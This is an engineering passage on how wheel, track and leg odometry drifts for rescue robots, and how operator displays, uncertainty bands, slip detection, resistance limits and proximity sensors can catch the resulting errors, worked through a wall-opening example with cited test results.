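A robot that drifts 3.5 cm sideways for every 40 cm it moves forward has a slip angle of 5°. The sensors on its tracks can't measure this sideways movement.

Experiments on smoother ground confirm that turning is the main problem. In *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025), Samson, Larrivée-Hardy and colleagues sent random commands to two wheeled robots, weighing 75 kg and 470 kg, that turn as tracked robots do, by running one side faster than the other. The robots drove 14.7 km on asphalt, grass, gravel, sand, mud and ice, while a motion sensor and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, tracked their actual movement. The heavier robot's turning error depended almost entirely on how sharp a turn was ordered,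 and its most predictable movement was driving straight at moderate speed.

The type of ground affected turning accuracy surprisingly little, except on ice. The lighter robot's median turning error was 0.74 radians per second in mud and 0.69 on asphalt. These figures are high because the random commands included far sharper turns than a careful operator would order. An operator therefore can't assume a turn will be accurate just because the ground looks firm.

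*Evaluation of Skid-Steering Kinematic Models for Subarctic Environments* (2020) found that, on snow and concrete, errors in predicted heading were largest when one side of the robot ran about twice as fast as the other. Errors in predicted distance showed no such pattern. *A Probabilistic Motion Model for Skid-Steer Wheeled Mobile Robot Navigation* (2024) links heading errors to turning at speed, so slowing down before a turn should reduce them.

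A gyroscope, which measures turning directly, removes much of this error. But its own small errors add up over time, and it can't detect a sideways slide.

### The opening in the wall, with errors

In the wall example, a robot 0.5 m across has to drive through an opening that leaves 0.2 m on each side. Suppose the software's estimate has the robot pointing straight at the opening, but it is really pointing 5° to the left. By the near side of the wall, 4 m ahead, it is

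4 m × tan 5° = 0.35 m

off line, and its left side hits the wall. The largest error with which it could enter the opening is arctan(0.2/4), or 2.9°. To get past the far edge as well, it has to stay within about 2.5°.

At 0.4 m/s, the robot's stopping distance is 0.68 m, including the delays in the video, the operator's reaction and the radio link. The robot's front edge is also 0.25 m ahead of its centre. To prevent contact with the wall, the operator therefore has to respond to something that happens before the robot's centre passes about 3.1 m, when the robot is 0.27 m off line.

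The robot uses up its 0.2 m of clearance after travelling 2.3 m. An operator who waits until the robot is clearly too far to one side therefore has only about 0.8 m, or two seconds, to react.

A distance error causes a different accident. If the heading is perfect but both tracks slip by 15%, a robot that measures distance only by its tracks covers 4.25 m on the instruction "Forward 5 m" and stops with its centre in the opening, halfway through the wall. It turns left as ordered, faces the side of the opening 0.2 m away, and hits it half a second after setting off again. The delays before braking add up to 1.5 seconds, so the operator has to notice during the turn that the robot is turning too early.

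The robot has to cover at least 4.75 m to clear the wall before it turns, so even 5% slip uses up the margin in this direction. With lidar, the robot could measure its distance from the wall and keep driving until it had actually covered 5 m. The slip would then delay it by a little over two seconds.

### When the displays disagree

An operator can't tell from the text of an instruction whether the robot is slipping, because "forward 5 m at 0.4 m/s" stays the same either way. Displays differ in what they reveal. Some draw the whole planned path at its fixed position on the map and project it onto the live video, while others draw only the robot's next movement, as a strip that starts at the robot.

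| What has gone wrong | Map view | Whole path on live video | Next movement on live video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution drift | the robot is beside its path | the path leads through the opening, but starts to one side of the robot | a strip ahead of the robot |
| Estimation drift | the robot is on its path | the path misses the opening | a strip ahead of the robot |
| Debris has moved | the old layout, until the sensors measure the change | the path runs into a new obstacle | the obstacle, if it lies in the strip |

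Execution drift is the easiest kind of drift to recognise, though it can look small. On a map that shows 10 m across 500 pixels, the entire 0.2 m clearance is ten pixels wide.

Under estimation drift, the map in the example shows the robot exactly on its line all the way to the wall. The overlay looks wrong, because the software draws the path straight ahead while the opening appears to the right, since the robot and its camera point 5° to the left. With the camera from the overlay example, the middle of the path is 52 pixels to the left of the middle of the opening, and about 22 pixels of the robot-wide strip lie over solid wall. The operator could see this before the robot starts moving.

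A sideways slide is harder to catch. If the robot faces the right way but drifts left at a slip angle of 5°, the path and the opening line up at the start. The strip reaches the edge of the wall only after 2.3 m, again leaving two seconds. The operator therefore has to keep comparing the views during the drive.

The map shows the path going through the opening, but the video shows it going into the wall. This disagreement is a warning that at least one of them is wrong, so the operator should stop the robot.

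A strip that shows only the next movement doesn't warn the operator when the robot's estimated pose is wrong. The software draws the strip from the current command without using the robot's position on the map, so an error in the pose doesn't shift it. The strip does show which way the robot is facing, and an operator who remembers the plan may notice that it points at the wall. But this doesn't necessarily mean the pose is wrong, since the robot may be about to turn.

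Live laser measurements on the map can also reveal a heading error. If the software plots them using the wrong heading, the opening appears 0.35 m to the right of its old position and the wall looks doubled. If the software keeps both versions of the wall, the free gap shrinks from 0.9 m to 0.55 m, and a planner with a modest safety margin will treat it as blocked. An operator who sees a known opening narrow like this should suspect an error in the robot's estimated pose before concluding that rubble has fallen.

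The views can also disagree when the pose is right. A wrong camera tilt moves the drawn path nearer or farther away, as the overlay example showed. Video delay causes errors when the robot turns. If the robot turns at 0.5 radians per second and the video is half a second old, the camera has turned 14° since it took the picture. Software that combines the old picture with the newest pose will draw the path far to one side. The operator should therefore compare the views while the robot is standing still or driving straight.

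In open rubble, a shift of 52 pixels may be hard to notice. Drawing thin outlines of mapped obstacles on the video would give the operator more to compare.

### How much robots drift

Girgin and Kilic (2026), in *OCELOT*, come closest to measuring drift on rubble. They walked a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, over several surfaces, including loose rock. They used planned routes with surveyed waypoints as the reference and checked them against video.

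Girgin and Kilic tested leg odometry, which works out the body's movement from the joints of the legs standing on the ground. It relies on the feet staying still, and *Tightly-Coupled LiDAR-IMU-Leg Odometry with Online Learned Leg Kinematics Incorporating Foot Tactile Information* (2025) describes it as unstable when the feet slip or the ground gives way. Girgin and Kilic compared their own method with two older ones and with VINS-Fusion and OpenVINS, two systems that combine a single camera with a motion sensor. The table gives the error in final position as a percentage of distance walked.

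| Method | Rock (136 m in total) | Pebble (235 m) | Grass (268 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girgin and Kilic's leg odometry | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Older leg odometry (2018) | 47% | 24% | 33% |
| Older leg odometry (2013) | 85% | 24% | 23% |
| VINS-Fusion, camera | 57% | 12% | 16% |
| OpenVINS, camera | 82% | 24% | 62% |

Every method did worst on rock. Even the best one was 11 m off at the end of runs that, judging by the figures, were about 68 m long. It measured the length of the route to within 2%, but its heading was wrong by 16° on average, more than three times the error in the wall example. An operator who checked only the distance travelled against the plan would have missed this error.

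The evidence is thin because the tests on rock covered only 136 m, or two runs of 68 m. The developers of the top-ranked method did the ranking, though they adapted the older methods to their robot and calibrated the cameras. The tests also used loose rock rather than a collapsed building, which would add tilted slabs, cables and dust.

The percentages can't simply be applied to a 5 m drive, because heading errors build up over time. However, drift can matter over short distances even on ground much easier than rubble. *TRACE* (2026) tested a learned form of leg odometry on a legged robot that walked 58.7 m on hard outdoor ground in a minute. The error over short stretches, apparently ten seconds of walking each, averaged 0.17 m, but in a tenth of the stretches it was more than 0.41 m, twice the clearance in the example.

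Wheel odometry has the same basic weakness. The standard equations in *Pure Inertial Navigation in Challenging Environments* (2026) assume that no wheel skids. *Learning Wheel Motion Uncertainty for Degeneracy-Aware LiDAR-Inertial Odometry on Quadrupedal Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) measures the position error when wheels do skid. The researchers let a robot with wheels on its legs slip on a plastic sack, dragged it by a tether, and kicked it so that it slid or lost contact with the ground. With only its wheels, legs and motion sensor, its average position error was between 0.64 and 1.44 m. Adding lidar reduced the error to between 0.06 and 0.22 m. Even so, 0.22 m is slightly more than the clearance in the example, and the tests didn't involve rubble.

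For tracked robots, the evidence is less direct. Turgeon-Roy, Ounally and colleagues (2026), in *Inertial Steering and Motion Prediction of Tracked Vehicles on Low-Adherence Surfaces*, drove a tracked vehicle on grass and on an ice rink. On the ice it slipped so much that they estimated its movement with lidar and a motion sensor instead of track measurements, matching the laser scans to the boards and structures around the rink. This works when the scanner has a clear view of solid objects, which is hard to guarantee in a dusty void.

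The best lidar results come from smoother ground. *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined lidar, cameras and a motion sensor on a legged robot that walked 2,966 m around a university campus, through stairs, dark corridors and dense smoke. The estimated position was only 0.2 m off at the end, but it may have been further off along the way. Campus stairs also don't shift under a robot's feet as rubble can.

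Sudden changes in height also cause drift. *Terrain-Awared LiDAR-Inertial Odometry for Legged-Wheel Robots Based on Radial Basis Function Approximation* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) addresses height drift on bumpy roads and stairs by fitting a smooth surface to the ground and keeping the robot's estimated position close to it. The resulting estimates were more accurate than those from existing methods. A smooth surface fits a heap of broken slabs poorly, so the method might help less on rubble.

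These results suggest that a rescue robot should not rely on its tracks or legs alone to estimate its position for more than a few metres. Lidar greatly reduces drift, but none of these lidar tests shows how much remains on rubble.

### Shorter instructions and new plans

The simplest remedy is to order shorter movements. If the heading may be wrong by an angle e and the clearance is c, the longest safe step is about

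L = c / tan e.

With 0.2 m of clearance, a robot can drive 2.3 m before hitting the wall if its heading is off by 5°, but only 0.7 m if it is off by 16°. Short steps help only if something corrects the pose between them. Five 1 m steps with the same uncorrected heading error hit the same wall as one 5 m step. At each stop, the operator has to compare the path with the live image, or the software has to match a new scan to the map. Four checks of five seconds each would add 20 seconds to a 12.5-second drive, which is reasonable for a narrow opening but tedious across a car park.

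It also helps to end a movement when the robot senses something rather than after a set distance. "Drive forward until the wall is behind you, then turn left" would have prevented the accident with 15% slip. The robot still has to recognise the wall, but errors from its tracks no longer determine where it turns.

Replanning works well for execution drift because the software calculates a new route from the robot's current pose. It also works for moved debris once the sensors have detected the change. Replanning alone does not help with estimation drift, because the new route starts from the same wrong pose. In the example, the software would keep calculating the same straight line until the robot hit the wall.

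The operator's approval may also not apply to a new route. An operator may have approved a path because it avoided a loose slab, and a replanned path could cross that slab. One solution is for the robot to stop and ask again when it is more than a set distance from the approved path, or when the map changes along that path. With a limit of 0.1 m, a robot drifting off at 5° would stop after travelling 1.1 m. Tighter limits lead to more requests, which make the operator more likely to approve out of habit.

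This check also depends on the pose estimate. When the estimate drifts, the robot appears to stay on the approved path and does not request new approval. A better rule would also make the approval expire after the robot has driven a certain distance without a reliable match between its scans and the map. The formula for the longest safe step is a starting point for choosing that distance, but the right value for rubble would need testing.

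### Showing how uncertain the pose is

Most position-estimation software calculates how uncertain its estimate is. An interface could use this to draw the path as a band that widens with distance. If the heading has a standard deviation of 3°, the band extends about 0.21 m to each side at 4 m. If the errors are normally distributed, the robot has a one in three chance of being more than 2.9° off and missing the opening. The operator would see that the band doesn't fit through the gap and could order a new scan before the robot moves.

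The uncertainty can also differ by direction. In a long corridor, a lidar can measure the robot's distance from each side wall, but not how far along the corridor it is, because the walls look the same all the way along. Zhao and colleagues' software therefore calculates a separate confidence for each direction and relies more on the cameras where the lidar is weak. When the researchers blocked the lidar's side view with cardboard, its weight in that direction dropped to 60%. Seeing these values would help an operator, because the robot in the wall example needs an accurate sideways position much more than an accurate distance.

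An uncertainty band that is too narrow is worse than none because it makes a risky movement look safe. If the software gives the standard deviation as 1° when it is really 3°, the calculated chance of missing the opening falls from a third to about 0.4%. Girgin and Kilic show that understating uncertainty also makes the estimate itself less accurate. When they reduced the assumed uncertainty of each footstep on rock to a quarter of its normal value, the estimated route veered away from the real one because the software gave too much weight to feet that were slipping.

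Measuring uncertainty realistically can also make the robot's estimated route more accurate. *Tightly-Coupled LiDAR-IMU-Wheel Odometry with Online Calibration of a Kinematic Model* (2024) tested a wheeled robot on grass and found that the estimated route was twice as accurate when the software accounted for uncertainty in its wheel measurements. The study left extremely uneven ground for future work.

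It is less clear whether such a band would improve operators' decisions. Cardinaels and colleagues tested a similar shaded area, but for driving, not for approving plans.

### Detecting slip

To detect slip, the software needs a measurement of the robot's speed that doesn't depend on its wheels or tracks. If the tracks run at 0.4 m/s and the lidar measures 0.34 m/s, the slip ratio is 15%. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) uses this comparison to judge how slippery indoor floors are, but its independent speed measurement comes partly from motion-capture equipment, which a rescue team wouldn't have. On rubble, that measurement would have to come from lidar or a camera.

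Legged robots can check each foot separately. Girgin and Kilic's software gives every foot two scores between 0 and 1, one for how firmly it presses on the ground and one for how still it is. It multiplies them to get a quality q and then sets the uncertainty of that foot's measurement to

σ = σ₀/q,

where σ₀ is the uncertainty of a perfect footstep. A foot that presses firmly but slides gets a low q, so it has little influence on the estimate. On rock, using both scores gave an average position error of 6.9 m, compared with 7.7 m for pressure alone and 7.1 m for stillness alone. The combination helps, but not dramatically.

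Other systems try to estimate a robot's slip and correct for it. In *Visual-based Kinematics and Pose Estimation for Skid-Steering Robots* (2020), some runs drifted by more than 12 m, and estimating the slip during the drive made the positions significantly more accurate. *Tightly-Coupled LiDAR-IMU-Wheel Odometry with an Online Neural Kinematic Model Learning* (2024) describes a neural network that trains on eight types of ground beforehand and keeps learning as the robot drives. This makes more sense on a long stretch of grass or mud than on rubble, where the grip can change with every brick and the software may have little time to learn a correction before it is out of date.

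A simple slip warning may be more useful to the operator than a precise correction. The operator would know that the last few metres of the pose estimate are suspect and that they should stop and compare the views.

### Resistance limits and movable obstacles

The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory built an early system that gave the operator some control over this kind of warning. Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble demonstrated it at a robotics competition in 2002 and describe it in *Dynamic-Autonomy for Urban Search and Rescue*. Their wheeled robot combined acceleration, battery current and wheel speed into a measure of unexpected resistance to its movement, which the screen showed as arcs coming from the wheels. The operator could set a limit, and the robot stopped when the resistance exceeded it.

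This stop doesn't need a map or a pose estimate, so estimation drift doesn't disable it. The operator could also switch off the robot's usual collision protection to push a chair or a door and still have the resistance limit as a safeguard. Bruemmer and colleagues don't report how often the limit triggered or whether it prevented damage.

Resistance does not reliably indicate slip. In Samson and colleagues' tests, mud piled up against the lighter robot's wheels during sharp turns and nearly stalled the motors, which a resistance limit should detect. On ice, the heavier robot's wheels spun easily while the robot barely moved, so the limit might never trigger. Loose gravel on a slab could have the same effect. A robot therefore also needs the comparison with an independent speed.

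*Adaptive Cost-Map-based Path Planning in Unknown Environments with Movable Obstacles* (Stan, Bezerra and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses the robot's speed to judge whether it can push an obstacle aside. The planner compares laser scans with an earlier map and provisionally marks new objects as movable unless they are close to a known wall. If the robot slows down while pushing an object, the software reclassifies it as heavy and penalizes routes through it. If the robot stalls, the software treats the object as immovable, and the robot backs out and takes another route.

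In simulation, a robot using a planner that could push objects reached its goal in 80 to 100% of trials, depending on the layout, with 20 trials per layout. A planner that couldn't push objects never got through the blocked corridors. The pushing planner was good at recognising light objects but classified heavy ones correctly in only 60 to 70% of trials. It sometimes misclassified a slow turn as a failed push, and drift in the robot's position shifted its map of the obstacles.

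Real slip could make these results worse. The software gets the robot's actual speed from odometry. If the odometry relied only on the wheels, a robot spinning its wheels against a heavy slab would appear to be moving at full speed, and the planner wouldn't detect that it was stuck. Lidar would reduce this risk.

The starting assumption is also a concern in rescue work, because a casualty lying in a corridor isn't on the earlier map and the planner could mark them as a movable object. Pushing debris can also bring down whatever it supports. An operator should therefore approve the robot's first contact with any object, preferably from the camera image.

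### Stops based on nearby obstacles

A sensor that measures the distance to nearby obstacles can stop the robot regardless of what the map shows. It is therefore the most dependable protection against estimation drift and moved debris, provided it covers the robot's full width.

The wall example shows why the width matters. With a 5° heading error, a narrow beam pointing straight ahead from the middle of the robot passes through the opening, 10 cm from its left edge. The sensor therefore measures free space while the robot's left side is heading for the wall. Sensors that cover the whole front would detect the edge in time. But if they stop the robot for anything within 25 cm, they will also stop a centred robot in this opening, which leaves only 20 cm on each side. The operator then has to reduce the limit, which also reduces the protection.

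Robots need separate sensors to detect holes. Bruemmer and colleagues' robot had infrared sensors underneath, pointed at the ground ahead, to stop it from driving off a landing. On rubble, such sensors would have to distinguish dangerous drops from the ordinary gaps between bricks.

Robots that measure obstacles directly also seem less affected by worsening odometry. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) compares a four-legged robot that uses distance sensors on its feet with one that builds a height map using odometry. As odometry noise rose from zero to four times its usual level, the success rate dropped by 51.7% with the map and by 24.3% with the foot sensors.

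After an automatic stop, an operator who sees a clear path on the map may press "resume". If estimation drift caused the stop, the robot will continue from the same wrong pose towards the same wall. Before resuming, the operator should compare the camera image with the map and have the software correct the pose if they disagree.
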